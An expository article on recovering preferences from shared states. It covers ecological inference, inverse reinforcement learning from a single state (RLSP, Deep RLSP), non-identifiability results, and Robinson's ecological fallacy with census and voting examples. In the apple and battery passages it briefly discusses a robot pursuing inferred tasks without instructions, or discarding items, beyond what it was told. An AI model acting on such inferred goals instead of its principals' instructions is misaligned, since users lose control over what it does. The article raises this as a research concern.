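# Recovering individual preferences from outcomes that many people shaped

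## Whose preferences does a shared state reflect?

When many people use the same place, trade in the same market or live under the same rules, their actions together produce a shared state, such as a path worn across a lawn or the price of bread. Because people acted on what they wanted, the shared state is evidence of their preferences. Economists, political scientists and, more recently, computer scientists have tried to infer those preferences from it. But an observer sees only the combined result, so it is hard to tell how much it reveals about any one person, or any one kind of person, who contributed to it.

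A *state* is the arrangement of a shared environment at the moment someone observes it, such as a kitchen with the mugs on the low shelf. A *preference* is one person's ordering or scoring of outcomes. Maria, for example, would rather have the mugs low than high. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) describes preferences as subjective comparative evaluations, of the form "A prefers X to Y". Theorists express them mathematically as a utility function, which gives higher numbers to the outcomes a person likes better. Computer scientists usually use a reward function, which serves much the same purpose.

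A state holds only the traces of choices, and preferences are distinct from choices, so inferring a preference requires an assumption even when the observer knows exactly who did what. In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed defining preference by choice and dropping mental states altogether, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, economists have largely not followed him. In the encyclopedia's example, whether someone prefers a batch of wood to a crate of bricks depends on whether she means to keep warm, build a shelter or make a sculpture. Similarly, somebody who lowers a window blind may want less glare or more privacy, or she may not care about the blind and have lowered it while dusting.

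### An office with one hundred desks

In a hypothetical office, 100 people work on one floor, 90 in group A and 10 in group B. A *group* is a set of people who share a known characteristic; the 90 might be engineers and the 10 accountants. Every desk has its own window blind, but the whole floor shares one thermostat. An observer comes in after hours, counts 70 open blinds out of 100, and reads 22 degrees on the thermostat. The observer knows the size of each group but not who sits where.

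A *unit* is one place or body for which the observer has only totals, such as the floor or an electoral precinct. The 70 open blinds and the head count of 90 and 10 are *aggregate data*, which are totals or averages for a unit, with no record of who did what.

Researchers often work with data like these. In *The Role of Confounders and Linearity in Ecological Inference*, Kuriwaki and McCartan (2026) give the example of an electoral district, which reports a vote total for a mixture of White, Black and Hispanic voters. Their other examples are economic data that cover regional markets rather than individual shoppers, and public health data that agencies pool by census area to preserve residents' privacy. Statistical agencies generally publish demographic and economic figures only as totals, either for privacy or because of how they collect the data, as McCartan and Kuriwaki note in *Identification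 and Semiparametric Estimation of Conditional Means from Aggregate Data* (2025). Estimating how groups behave from such totals is called *ecological inference*. It is hard because the same neighbourhood totals can fit very different patterns among the individuals who live there, as Elzayn, Goldin and colleagues explain in *Monotone Ecological Inference* (2025).

Each person in the office sets one blind, so the number of open blinds is a sum of separate choices. The thermostat, by contrast, shows a single joint outcome that all 100 people have to live with.

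An observer with a seating plan can work out who did what with the blinds by walking round and noting whose are open. The plan is almost no help with the thermostat, since no part of the 22 degrees belongs to the person at desk 14. Even a log of everyone who touched the dial would leave out the people who wanted a different temperature and never got up.

Many real situations contain both sums of individual choices and joint outcomes. In an election, the vote totals are sums of individual ballots, but the winner is a joint outcome. Markets are similar. *Identification in Economic Model Construction* (Koopmans, 1949) begins its examples with a competitive market for one commodity, where the demand and supply lines cross at the market price and quantity. The quantity sold is the sum of what the buyers bought, but the price is a joint outcome that sellers shaped as much as buyers did. An observer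 who sees one price and one quantity has only a single point, where any number of different demand and supply lines could cross.

For *Window Blinds as a Potential Energy Saver*, Rubin, Collins and Tibbott (1978) photographed the venetian blinds in the offices of the US National Bureau of Standards at different times of day and year. The positions were quite stable within each study week, but that alone is ambiguous, because a contented person and an indifferent one both leave the blind where it is. The researchers also deliberately set some blinds at extreme positions, and the occupants quickly changed them. This is much better evidence that the occupants cared, but it came from moving the blinds, which an observer who only looks does not do.

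### What it means to identify a preference

The observer may have miscounted the blinds or come on an odd day. More observation, or more careful observation, fixes errors like these, but it does not supply the missing seating plan. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, distinguishes statistical imprecision, which shrinks as a sample grows, from identification problems, which remain however large the sample gets. He credits Koopmans with first formalising the distinction. Koopmans supposed that the researcher already knows perfectly how the observations are distributed, and then asked what is still unknown. Basse and Bojinov (2020), in *A general theory of identification*, describe statistical inference as being about "how" to learn from data and identification as being about "what" one can learn from them.

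*Identification* concerns whether unlimited data of a given kind would determine a quantity, given the assumptions the observer is willing to make. If the data would determine a single value, economists call this *point identification*. The share of open blinds on the whole floor is point identified because the observer can count them. If the data would only narrow the quantity to a range, that is *partial identification*. Group A's share of open blinds is partially identified because group B's ten members cannot account for all 70 open blinds. Many of them must belong to group A, but the observer cannot tell exactly how many. A count of 70 is consistent with all ten members of group B leaving their blinds open or all ten closing them, so without a further assumption, it does not identify group B's share at all.

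A range of possible values can be enough to compare two groups. Elzayn and colleagues used county totals to compare Covid-19 vaccination among Democrats and Republicans in the United States. They assumed that local policies and norms push vaccination in the same direction as any gap between party members within a county. On that assumption, they estimated that between 61 and 81 percent of Democrats and between 33 and 56 percent of Republicans were vaccinated. These ranges do not overlap, so if the assumption holds, Democrats had the higher vaccination rate.

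Gathering more data of the same type often does not help with an identification problem. Dominitz and Manski (2025) give the example of income surveys in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*. In the Current Population Survey, a large US household survey, more than 40 percent of income answers are missing. Interviewers could double the number of households, but at the same response rate they would know no more about the people who decline to answer. They would need a different type of data, such as administrative records, or an assumption, such as that people who decline earn about the same as similar people who answer. Stronger assumptions make the conclusion less credible, which Manski calls the Law of Decreasing Credibility. In the office, a questionnaire about the temperature would provide a different type of data, whereas a more accurate thermometer would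 only add to the type already collected.

### Three questions in one

"Whose preferences does the state reflect?" sounds like one question, and people often answer it as if it were. It contains at least three:

- What does each group want?
- Whose wants shaped the state?
- Whose wants ought to count?

The thermostat shows how easily the first two get mixed up. Everyone on the floor might like 22 degrees. Most of group A might prefer it cooler, but one of the accountants sits next to the dial and controls it. Group B might find 22 degrees too cold but have given up asking for a change last winter. Or a facilities manager in another building might have picked the number without any input from the floor. What people want and who got their way differ across these cases, but the reading is the same. Someone who concludes that "the office likes 22 degrees" has assumed, probably without noticing,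 that everyone's preferences affected the outcome equally.

What people prefer and who influenced the outcome are separate questions, and answering one does not answer the other. If a survey showed that all ten members of group B want a warmer floor, the observer still would not know whether any of them had ever moved the dial. If the building's records showed that the manager had set it, the observer would know who had the influence but not what the occupants like. Both are questions of fact, and the right kind of observation can help answer either.

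Facts about people's preferences and actions don't determine whose wants ought to count. Knowing everyone's ideal temperature, how much each person minds being cold, and who had touched the dial would not settle whether ten people who suffer badly in the cold should outweigh ninety who would mildly prefer it. Manski describes how welfare economics, the branch of economics that compares policies by how well off they leave people, relies on values to define social welfare and on science for what is known about the consequences of each choice. He quotes Samuelson, who thought economists could properly study the consequences of value judgments "whether or not they are shared by the theorist". A utilitarian adds up everyone's welfare, while other economists include a principle of fairness or some paternalism.

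Facts matter once somebody has chosen such a rule. A person who wants to minimise total discomfort on the floor needs to know how uncomfortable people are. But nobody can establish by observing the office that total discomfort is the right thing to minimise, and the current reading is an especially poor guide. Leaving the dial at 22 because it is already there lets whoever had the most influence in the past keep that influence.

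### Why start from a state at all

Despite these difficulties, a state is an attractive source of evidence about preferences, mainly because it already exists. Nobody has to design a questionnaire or persuade anyone to fill it in; Lindner, Shah and colleagues (2021), in *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past*, call the information "effectively free". A state also reflects what people did rather than what they say they did. Kuriwaki and McCartan point out that in surveys, the usual alternative to vote totals, both the samples and the reports of how people voted may be unrepresentative.

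A state can also reveal preferences that people would forget to mention. Few people instructing a household robot would think to tell it not to break the vases. Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019), in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, observed that a place where people have been acting is "already optimized for what humans want", and they built a method to infer one person's preferences from a single state. If the vases are still intact after someone has walked past them for months, that person was probably being careful.

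Roboticists have applied the general idea to tidying, so that a robot putting away groceries doesn't have to ask where every jar goes. Ramachandruni and Chernova (2025), in *Personalized Robotic Object Rearrangement from Scene Context*, test methods that infer a user's habits from how objects are already arranged on the shelves. Their data are 432 arrangements of household objects, made by 72 people in settings such as a pantry or a fridge. Each arrangement was made by one person, so the question of whose preferences it reflects doesn't arise. In a kitchen shared by two cooks, a shelf might be a compromise, or it might follow one cook's preferences over the other's. The review of earlier work in *EgoAsk* (2026), a paper on household robots that learn about their users' belongings, treats ownership as a separate thing to learn. Some methods infer where things go from past and present arrangements,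 while others learn who owns them by identifying the people in the home and noting who carries what.

Lindner and colleagues warn that the observer must separate what someone deliberately arranged from what that person could not control, even when only one person is involved. In their example, Bob's room is messy because he is too busy to clean it, so the mess is a poor guide to how clean he would like the room to be.

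Inferring preferences is harder with a hundred people in place of Bob. The observer knows how many blinds are open but not whose. People also react to each other, so someone may lower her blind only because a neighbour's open one throws sun across her screen. Some people have more influence than others, most obviously at the thermostat, where the person beside the dial may matter more than fifty people at the far end of the room. Finally, the observer has seen the office only once, and people are less consistent than a single observation suggests. In one example from Ramachandruni and Chernova, the same user puts the peanut butter on different shelves on different occasions, and a robot that had seen only one of those arrangements could easily have mistaken a loose habit for a rule. If 99 of the 100 people moved out, the first three problems would disappear, but this last one would remain.

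## Inferring one person's preferences from a single state

When only one person has used a place, nobody else's preferences have shaped its state. Shah and colleagues designed their method, Reward Learning by Simulating the Past (RLSP), for this case. It is a type of *inverse reinforcement learning*, which infers a reward function from a person's behaviour by assuming that the person was pursuing that reward. Researchers normally use a record of the person's actions, but RLSP has only the resulting state, so it considers every sequence of actions that could have produced it.

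In the paper's main example, Alice has been living in a room with a vase in the middle. A robot arrives and finds the vase intact. Alice tells it to go to the purple door but forgets to mention the vase, which stands in the way. The robot has to work out whether she would mind if the vase broke.

### How the model expects Alice to choose

To get from a state to a preference, the robot needs a model of how preferences lead to actions. RLSP uses the *Boltzmann-rational* model, in which a person usually picks the better action but sometimes doesn't. Let $Q(s,a)$ be the total reward Alice can expect, now and later, if she takes action $a$ in state $s$. She then takes that action with probability

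$$\pi(a\mid s)=\frac{\exp Q(s,a)}{\sum_{a'}\exp Q(s,a')}.$$

If she has two options, she takes the better one about 73 percent of the time when their values differ by 1, and more than 99 percent of the time when they differ by 5. So under this model she sometimes makes mistakes, but she rarely picks an option that is much worse.

Many versions multiply the values by a rationality parameter, $\beta$. At $\beta=0$ the person chooses at random, and when $\beta$ is very high she almost always takes the best option. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, justify the formula by imagining someone who settles for choices that are good enough on average. The Boltzmann formula describes the most random pattern of choice that meets her standard, so using it adds no further assumption about which mistakes she makes.

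Economists have long used the same formula, called the multinomial logit model, but they interpret it differently. Rawat and Rust (2026) explain in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that the people in the economists' models always choose what they like best, and look erratic only because the observer can't see everything that matters to them. If Alice takes the long way round one morning, she may have had a lapse, or she may have wanted to look out of the window. Both interpretations give the same choice probabilities, so the choices alone don't show how much of the apparent noise is preference.

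### Working back from the state to the reward

The researchers describe each state with a short list of numbers called features, $f(s)$. For the vase room, these are the number of broken vases, whether Alice is standing on a carpet, and whether she is at one of the doors. Her reward is a weighted sum of the features, $r(s)=\theta^{\top}f(s)$, and the robot has to find the weights $\theta$. A large negative weight on broken vases would mean she cares a lot about keeping vases whole.

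RLSP starts with a guess at $\theta$. Given the guess, the Boltzmann model provides the probability of every action Alice might have taken. Multiplying these along a possible past, together with the probability that each action had the effect it did, gives the probability of that whole past. The method then adds up the probabilities of all the pasts that end in the observed state $s_0$:

$$p(s_0\mid\theta)=\sum_{\text{pasts}}p(s_{-T})\prod_{t=-T}^{-1}\pi_t(a_t\mid s_t,\theta)\,P(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t).$$

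Here $T$ is the number of time steps Alice has been acting, and $P$ describes how the world responds to her actions. The best estimate is the $\theta$ that makes the observed state most probable, adjusted for any prior belief about the weights.

To find it, the method repeatedly moves $\theta$ in the direction that raises this probability fastest, which is the gradient:

$$\nabla_\theta\ln p(s_0\mid\theta)=\sum_{\text{pasts}}p(\text{past}\mid s_0,\theta)\,\nabla_\theta\ln p(\text{past},s_0\mid\theta).$$

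Each possible past contributes to the change in the weights in proportion to how likely it is given the observed state. If actions have no random effects, its contribution is the features Alice met along that past minus the features that someone with the guessed weights would be expected to meet. Suppose the observed state contains an intact vase, and the current guess is that Alice enjoys breaking vases. Nobody in the room mends vases, so no past that leads to this state contains a breakage, but a simulated Alice with the guessed weights breaks the vase most of the time. The update therefore lowers the weight on broken vases. The weights stop changing when the two feature counts match on average across the possible pasts.

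The method needs a lot of information in advance. The robot must know the dynamics of the room (what each action does and what happens without any action) to distinguish Alice's work from what would have happened anyway. Someone must also have specified the right features, since RLSP can't find a preference about something that has no feature. Finally, the robot needs the horizon $T$, because a vase that has survived for a year is better evidence of care than one that has survived for a minute. Shah and colleagues call these assumptions unrealistic and present the work as a demonstration of the idea.

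### Tests in five small worlds

The researchers tested RLSP in gridworlds, which are simple simulated rooms made of squares. They had written Alice's true reward, so they could check the robot's behaviour against it.

RLSP assumes that Alice has already arranged things to her liking, so the inferred reward tends to rank the observed state above all others, and a robot that pursued only that reward would often do nothing. In the 2020 dissertation *Extracting and Using Preference Information from the State of the World*, Shah calls this a "status quo bias". In the tests, the robot therefore maximised a weighted sum of the inferred reward and the reward in its instructions.

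The researchers compared RLSP with a robot that only followed instructions and with two that were also penalized for side effects. One penalty was for any change to the observed features. The other was for making states harder to reach. Breaking a vase, for example, does this to every state in which the vase is intact.

| Environment | Instructions only | Penalty for change | Penalty for lost reachability | RLSP |
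|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vase | failed | succeeded | succeeded | succeeded |
| Toy train | failed | failed | succeeded | succeeded |
| Apples | failed | failed | failed | succeeded |
| Batteries, full instructions | succeeded | only with a small penalty | only with a small penalty | succeeded |
| Batteries, partial instructions | failed | failed | failed | succeeded |
| Far-away vase | failed | succeeded | succeeded | failed |

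In the vase room, RLSP gave broken vases a negative weight, and the robot walked around the vase. It also gave carpets a small positive weight, because Alice's likely routes happened to cross them. The toy train room adds a train that runs along a track and breaks if someone steps on it. RLSP put no weight on the train's location, because it didn't help explain the state. The robot with a penalty for change broke the train immediately, because a broken train stays where it is.

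In the apple environment, the robot had no instructions. The basket was empty when Alice began and held two apples when the robot arrived, and RLSP inferred that she wanted apples picked. Only the RLSP robot went on to harvest apples. Shah and colleagues aren't sure this is desirable, since a robot might carry out a task it has inferred instead of the one Alice sets.

In the battery test, Alice began with two spare batteries and ended with one, and the train was still running. RLSP inferred both that she wanted the train to run and that she disliked having batteries around, because these two preferences are hard to tell apart from the state alone. The robot behaved correctly anyway, but in a different house, a robot that had inferred that Alice disliked batteries might throw the spare ones away.

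RLSP failed when the vase was far from any route Alice would sensibly have taken. It gave broken vases a weight near zero, and the robot walked through the vase on its way to the door. An intact vase is evidence that Alice cares about it only if she had a real opportunity to break it. Similarly, Shah and colleagues point out that people want oxygen in the air, but RLSP would not infer this because human action didn't put it there.

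In these tests the robot knew where Alice had started. When the researchers instead treated every starting state as equally likely, RLSP still worked in the first four environments, though usually with smaller weights. The robot no longer wrongly favored carpets, and it now avoided the far-away vase. If Alice might have started at the purple door, her shortest route could have gone through the vase, so finding it intact became evidence about her preferences. Removing knowledge of the starting state improved these results because the method no longer relied on a handful of possible routes.

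A wrong horizon hurt performance more. If RLSP assumed that Alice had taken only one or two steps, it learned little, because almost any goal could explain them. If it assumed far too many steps, it still learned what to avoid but misjudged what she was trying to do. For example, picking only two apples in 100 steps would imply that Alice wasn't very keen on apples. With the batteries, the only way to explain the state after 100 steps was that she had waited until the 98th to put the battery in. At worst, though, the robot did about as well as it would have with its instructions alone.

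### Larger environments and later methods

RLSP considers every possible past, which is feasible in a gridworld but not in a realistic environment. Its 2021 successor, Deep RLSP, by Lindner and colleagues, samples possible pasts instead. One neural network predicts which action had just led to a given state, and another predicts the state before that action. By alternating between the two, the program simulates backwards from the observed state. It then simulates forwards from where it ends up, using the current estimate of the reward, and adjusts the reward weights to reduce the difference between the two simulations. Another network learns the features, so nobody has to write them by hand.

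Deep RLSP was tested on simulated bodies in a physics simulator, including the "cheetah", a two-legged runner. A policy, or rule for choosing actions, trained on the true reward for running forwards scored 13,236. Given one state from that policy and no reward, Deep RLSP scored 4,591 on average. A much cruder method, which ignores the past and rewards the robot for staying similar to the observed state, scored 6,466. For running backwards the gap was larger, with the cruder method scoring 12,443 and Deep RLSP 5,730. Apparently one state is enough to show that the cheetah is running, without any reconstruction of how it got there.

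Simulating the past was more useful for harder behaviour. From a single state of a cheetah balancing on its front leg, Deep RLSP learned to balance fairly well, although it sometimes fell over, while the cruder method learned nothing similar. A jumping skill took 50 states to reproduce closely. Lindner and colleagues suggest that the balancing state was more informative because its low joint speeds ruled out a flip, whereas a cheetah in mid-air could be doing many things. (The states in these experiments included speeds as well as positions, which a photograph of a room would not.)

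These tests also favoured the method because no person produced the states. In the running tests, the states came from a policy trained with an algorithm that optimises almost exactly the noisy rationality that Deep RLSP assumes in people, so the results provide little evidence of how the method would perform with a forgetful or inconsistent human.

Later work has removed some of RLSP's other assumptions. In *Inferring the Future by Imagining the Past*, Chandra, Chen and colleagues (2023) describe RLSP as highly sensitive to the horizon. Their algorithm considers pasts of every length and allows for the person being partway through a task when observed. It uses a technique from computer graphics, where programs trace light backwards from the camera because very few rays traced forwards from a lamp would reach it. With only 10 samples per candidate goal, its inferences correlated strongly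 with the judgments of 200 participants per experiment who saw the same snapshots. However, it picks from a list of possible goals and does not estimate a full set of weights.

*Social inferences from physical evidence via Bayesian event reconstruction*, by Lopez-Brau, Kwon and Jara-Ettinger, describes an earlier experiment in which 40 people saw pictures of rooms that were empty except for a pile of cookie crumbs. They judged which door the person who dropped the crumbs had come in by and which corner she was heading for. Their average answers correlated at 0.94 with those of a model that reconstructs possible paths. Both studies compared models with human guesses rather than with what any real person had wanted, so they are evidence about how people make these inferences, not about how often those inferences are right.

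### Why one person is already ambiguous

Even a complete record of Alice's behaviour would be consistent with many different rewards. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out the full set of rewards for which a given policy is optimal. That set always includes a reward of zero everywhere, because every policy is then equally good. The Boltzmann model rules out the zero reward, because an Alice with no preferences would wander at random. But Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, show that a range of rewards still produces the same noisy behaviour in any one environment. They also show that observing the same person in sufficiently different environments can resolve this ambiguity. In their 2026 survey, Rawat and Rust still list the ambiguity as a basic challenge for both economists and computer scientists.

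Some of the ambiguity is harmless, since doubling all of Alice's rewards or adding 10 to each leaves her ranking of outcomes unchanged. A much worse ambiguity arises if the observer doesn't know how rational she is. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, model a person as a reward function $R$ and a *planner* $p$, which stands for everything that turns wants into actions, including biases. The observer sees only the resulting policy, $\pi=p(R)$. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that for any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function.

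The one-line proof is to choose a planner that produces the observed policy whatever the reward is. A less trivial example is Alice carefully walking around the vase. She may like intact vases and plan well, or she may want the vase broken and reliably do the opposite of what she wants. In general, any explanation $(p,R)$, with planner $p$ and reward $R$, has a counterpart $(-p,-R)$ that predicts exactly the same behaviour. More observation does not help, because the result already assumes that the observer knows Alice's policy perfectly.

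Armstrong and Mindermann argue that simplicity doesn't favour the sensible explanation over its mirror image, absurd as the mirror image seems. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an explanation. Reversing both the planner and the reward adds only a couple of minus signs, so the mirror image is about as simple as the original. An explanation in which Alice wants nothing and just acts as she does is probably simpler than any realistic account of human biases. This part of the argument is only semi-formal, since program length depends on the programming language, and there is no agreed definition of a reasonable one.

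People infer each other's preferences all the time, so the result implies that they rely on assumptions that behaviour alone does not supply, such as a shared sense of what counts as a mistake. The Boltzmann model is one such assumption. It works if Alice's mistakes are random but goes wrong if they are systematic. If she leaves the milk out every morning because she forgets it, we would infer from the model that she likes it there. Researchers have studied some specific departures from rationality. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026), for example, considers a person who is still discovering what she likes, and infers her reward from her actions as she improves, but a single state would not show whether she was improving.

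Alice's beliefs may be unknown as well. In one of Chandra and colleagues' examples, a student walks away from a Korean food truck to look behind a wall, where a Lebanese truck is parked. She may prefer Lebanese food, or she may be hoping for a Mexican truck that isn't there. Their algorithm allows for both explanations.

### Replacing Alice with many people

Lindner and colleagues acknowledge that in any realistic environment the state results from many people acting at once, each constrained by the others, and that this will probably require new algorithms. Writing down the likelihood is easy enough. With $n$ people whose weights are $\theta_1,\dots,\theta_n$, it becomes

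$$p(s_0\mid\theta_1,\dots,\theta_n)=\sum_{\text{pasts}}p(s_{-T})\prod_{t=-T}^{-1}\Big[\prod_{i=1}^{n}\pi_t^{i}(a_t^{i}\mid s_t,\theta_i)\Big]P(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t^{1},\dots,a_t^{n}).$$

Each past now includes everyone's actions. The formula assumes that people choose without anticipating what the others will do, which is often false.

Suppose that two of these people, Ann and Ben, have identical roles. They have the same options, they are equally likely to start in any given place, their actions have the same effects, and both have gone home by the time the observer arrives. For every past in the sum, there is a twin in which Ann does everything Ben did and Ben does everything Ann did. The twin ends in the same observed state. If Ann and Ben also exchange preferences, the twin is exactly as probable as the original past was before. The total therefore doesn't change:

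$$p(s_0\mid\theta_{\text{Ann}},\theta_{\text{Ben}},\dots)=p(s_0\mid\theta_{\text{Ben}},\theta_{\text{Ann}},\dots).$$

So the state is equally probable whether Ann is careful and Ben is careless or the reverse. No amount of such data can show which of them is careful. An observer with no prior reason to distinguish them must end up with the same beliefs about both.

In an example from Chandra and colleagues, a guard is chasing a thief through a museum with four doors, one of them the exit. The algorithm has to infer which door is the exit and which person is the thief. Even though both people were visible, when they stood in symmetrical positions the algorithm was confident about the exit but could not tell who was the thief.

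Swapping only hides which person is which, so the observer might still learn that one person out of ten is careless without learning who. How much the observer can learn this way depends on how detailed the state is, and a vase that is either intact or broken has very little detail.

### Ten people and one vase

Ten people each walk past a vase once. Each is careful with probability 0.8, independently of the others. A careful person never breaks the vase, and a careless one breaks it with probability 0.5 if it is still standing. Each person therefore leaves a standing vase intact with probability $0.8+0.2\times0.5=0.9$, and the vase survives all ten with probability $0.9^{10}$, or about 0.35.

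If the vase is intact, the probability that a given person, say Ann, is careful rises to

$$\frac{0.8\times0.9^{9}}{0.9^{10}}=\frac{0.8}{0.9}\approx0.889.$$

If Ann and nine other people walk past a vase and it is still intact, all ten of them left it standing. The intact vase is therefore as good a sign about Ann as it would be if she had been the only person there.

If the vase is broken, the probability that Ann is careful becomes

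$$\frac{0.8\times(1-0.9^{9})}{1-0.9^{10}}\approx0.752.$$

This is barely below the observer's initial 0.8 probability that Ann is careful. If Ann had been the only passer-by, the probability would have dropped to zero. With two passers-by it would be 0.42, and with a hundred it would be almost exactly 0.8. A broken vase proves that at least one person is careless, but with ten passers-by the observer should still think each one is probably careful.

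An intact vase stays informative however many people pass, but it is less likely to survive as more do. After a hundred people, the chance that it is still standing is about 1 in 38,000. In a busy place, the observer will nearly always find the vase broken and learn almost nothing about any particular person.

The calculation treats each person's carefulness as independent of everyone else's, which may be too pessimistic. Shah and colleagues suggest separating background preferences, which everyone would share, from tasks, which would vary from person to person. Not breaking vases is a background preference, while going to a particular door is a task. They propose this as a way to work out which parts of a state a robot should leave alone, but did not test it. The assumption of a shared preference is plausible for vases, since few people want them broken, whatever their task.

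The state is much more informative if people share preferences. Suppose that either all ten people are careful, with probability 0.8, or all ten are careless. Ten careless people would leave the vase intact less than once in a thousand times, so an intact vase raises the probability that Ann is careful to 0.9998 instead of 0.889. A broken vase lowers it to zero. But this confidence depends almost entirely on the assumption that the ten people are alike. If nine are careful and one is careless, the vase has an even chance of surviving. A robot that assumes they are alike will then be wrong about one person if the vase survives and about nine if it breaks.

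## Why group patterns mislead about individuals, and what they do prove

Unlike an observer with one broken vase, social scientists usually have totals for many units and can compare them. But even if floors with more accountants have more open blinds, the accountants might have closed every one of their own. Concluding from the floor totals that accountants like their blinds open would be an example of the *ecological fallacy*, which means inferring that a pattern among units also holds among the individuals in them. ("Ecological" here refers to the study of areas and the populations living in them.)

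### Robinson's census figures

The best-known demonstration is Robinson's 1950 paper, *Ecological Correlations and the Behavior of Individuals*, which used the 1930 US census to compare correlations among people with correlations among areas. A correlation is a number between −1 and 1 that measures how closely two characteristics go together. Robinson correlated being Black with being illiterate across individuals, and the percentage of residents who were Black with the percentage who were illiterate across areas. Sociologists at the time routinely used correlations among areas to study individuals because they had no data on them.

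| Correlation with illiteracy | Individuals | 48 states | Nine regional divisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Being Black | 0.203 | 0.773 | 0.946 |
| Being foreign-born | 0.118 | −0.526 | −0.619 |

Among people aged ten and over, 16.3 percent of Black people and 2.7 percent of white people were illiterate. The gap is large, but the individual correlation is low because most people in both groups could read. Anyone who mistook 0.946 for the individual correlation would have thought that race almost determined whether a person could read.

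For birthplace, a researcher with only the state totals would have got even the direction of the relationship with illiteracy wrong. Immigrants were more often illiterate than people born in the United States (9.9 percent against 3.1 percent), yet states with more immigrants had less illiteracy, because immigrants had tended to settle in states where the native-born population was more literate.

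In 2011, the sociologist Manfred te Grotenhuis found small errors in Robinson's figures. With the correct state data, the correlation between foreign birth and illiteracy is −0.46 instead of −0.53. Starmans (2018) points out in *Expeditie Robinson* that the errors don't affect the argument.

A more substantial challenge is that Robinson left out conditions in the states themselves, such as school segregation. In *Response*, Subramanian, Jones and colleagues (2009) reanalysed the same census with a model that included each person's race and birthplace, along with whether their state had Jim Crow education laws, which segregated schools. The mix of people in each state could not account for the large differences in illiteracy between states. Allowing for those differences also considerably weakened the association between illiteracy and a person's own race or birthplace. According to Harvard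 Medical School, the researchers found more illiteracy in the segregated states among both Black and white people, with a stronger effect on Black people.

Subramanian and colleagues warn of an "individualistic fallacy", in which a researcher looks only at individuals and misses the effect of where they live. An observer in the office could make the same mistake, even with a full seating plan. If accountants close their blinds more often, the reason might be that they sit on the sunny side rather than that they prefer less light.

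### What aggregation hides

To see how a pattern can reverse, suppose a different office has two floors, one sunny and one shady, with 100 people on each.

| Floor | Group A blinds open | Group B blinds open | All blinds open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunny | 36 of 90 | 1 of 10 | 37 of 100 |
| Shady | 40 of 50 | 25 of 50 | 65 of 100 |

On each floor, group B's members are 30 percentage points less likely than group A's to have their blinds open. But the observer sees only the last column and the number of people in each group. The floor with more members of group B has more open blinds, so group B appears to like them open.

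The covariance, which is the correlation before anyone rescales it to lie between −1 and 1, shows where the information went. Let $X$ be 1 for a member of group B and 0 for anyone else, let $Y$ be 1 for an open blind and 0 for a closed one, and let $U$ be the person's unit, here the floor. Then

$$\operatorname{Cov}(X,Y)=\underbrace{E[\operatorname{Cov}(X,Y\mid U)]}_{\text{within units}}+\underbrace{\operatorname{Cov}(E[X\mid U],\,E[Y\mid U])}_{\text{between units}}.$$

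To prove this, we write each person's distance from the overall average as her distance from her floor's average plus that floor average's distance from the overall average. Multiplying each person's distance for $X$ by her distance for $Y$ and averaging over everyone gives the two terms above. The cross terms vanish because distances from a floor's own average add up to zero on that floor.

In the two-floor office, the within-unit part is −0.051 and the between-unit part is +0.028, so the total is −0.023. Only the +0.028 can be calculated from aggregate data. To calculate the within-unit part, an observer would also need to know whose blinds were open on each floor. The within-unit part is usually more informative about preferences than the between-unit part, because it compares people on the same floor, who face similar light.

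Robinson derived the same relation for correlations. It is simplest when the two characteristics cluster by area to the same degree, so that a share $c$ of the variance of each lies between units. The individual correlation $r$ is then an average of the correlation between units, $r_e$, and the correlation within them, $r_w$:

$$r=c\,r_e+(1-c)\,r_w.$$

If a tenth of the variance lies between areas and the correlation within areas is 0.12, a correlation of 0.2 across individuals requires a correlation of 0.92 between area averages. Correlations between areas can therefore be very high even when most of the variation among people is unrelated to where they live, because averaging over an area such as a state removes most individual differences, and the differences that remain can be almost perfectly correlated.

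### The Wallace vote

In the 1968 US presidential election, the segregationist George Wallace won more than a third of the vote in the former Confederate states. Kuriwaki and McCartan plot his support by county in North and South Carolina against the Black share of the voting-age population. Wallace did worse in South Carolina counties with a higher Black share, but better in such counties in North Carolina. The North Carolina pattern could be misread as showing that Black voters there favoured a candidate who was campaigning against civil rights.

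Black voters almost certainly did not support Wallace in large numbers. In an academic survey of the election, among Black respondents in the former Confederacy who said they had voted, only 0.3 percent reported voting for him. People may misreport their votes, but misreporting would have to be enormous for Black support to explain why Wallace did better in areas of North Carolina with more Black residents. Kuriwaki and McCartan instead attribute the pattern to white voters, who they say supported Wallace more heavily in those areas.

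A simple calculation shows how that could happen. Suppose that no Black voter supports Wallace, and compare a county where 10 percent of voters are Black with one where 40 percent are. If 30 percent of white voters support him in both, his share falls from 27 percent in the first county to 18 percent in the second. If white support is instead 20 percent in the first county and 50 percent in the second, his share rises from 18 percent to 30 percent. Black voters' preferences are the same in both cases. (The real figures are messier, partly because turnout differed by race.)

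The county pattern points to the right conclusion in South Carolina and the wrong one in North Carolina, but you can't tell which is right from the county totals alone. Observers in 1968 knew from the survey and from the politics of the time. Regression estimates would have the same problem, because they extend the line through the counties to an imaginary all-Black county.

Sometimes the group in question did not take part. In the Netherlands in the 1980s, a far-right party did relatively well in districts with many foreign workers, who were not allowed to vote.

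### Redrawing the units

The pattern also depends on how the observer divides the desks into units. In the two-floor office, the total covariance is −0.023 under any division, but the division determines how much of it lies between units. If the units are the floors, the between-unit part is +0.028. If one unit contained all of group A and the other all of group B, the between-unit part would be the full −0.023.

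The correlation between two quantities across areas can depend on how the boundaries are drawn, which geographers call the modifiable areal unit problem. *A Unified Theory of Scale* (Huang, 2026) illustrates this with a simulated map of 400 small areas, on which two quantities have a correlation of 0.35. Joining the areas into 20 connected zones in different ways produced correlations across zones from −0.95 to 1.00. The paper also proves that someone who can see the data can obtain any correlation from −1 to 1 with as few as three zones, provided that the map can be divided as finely as necessary and the two quantities are not exactly linearly related.

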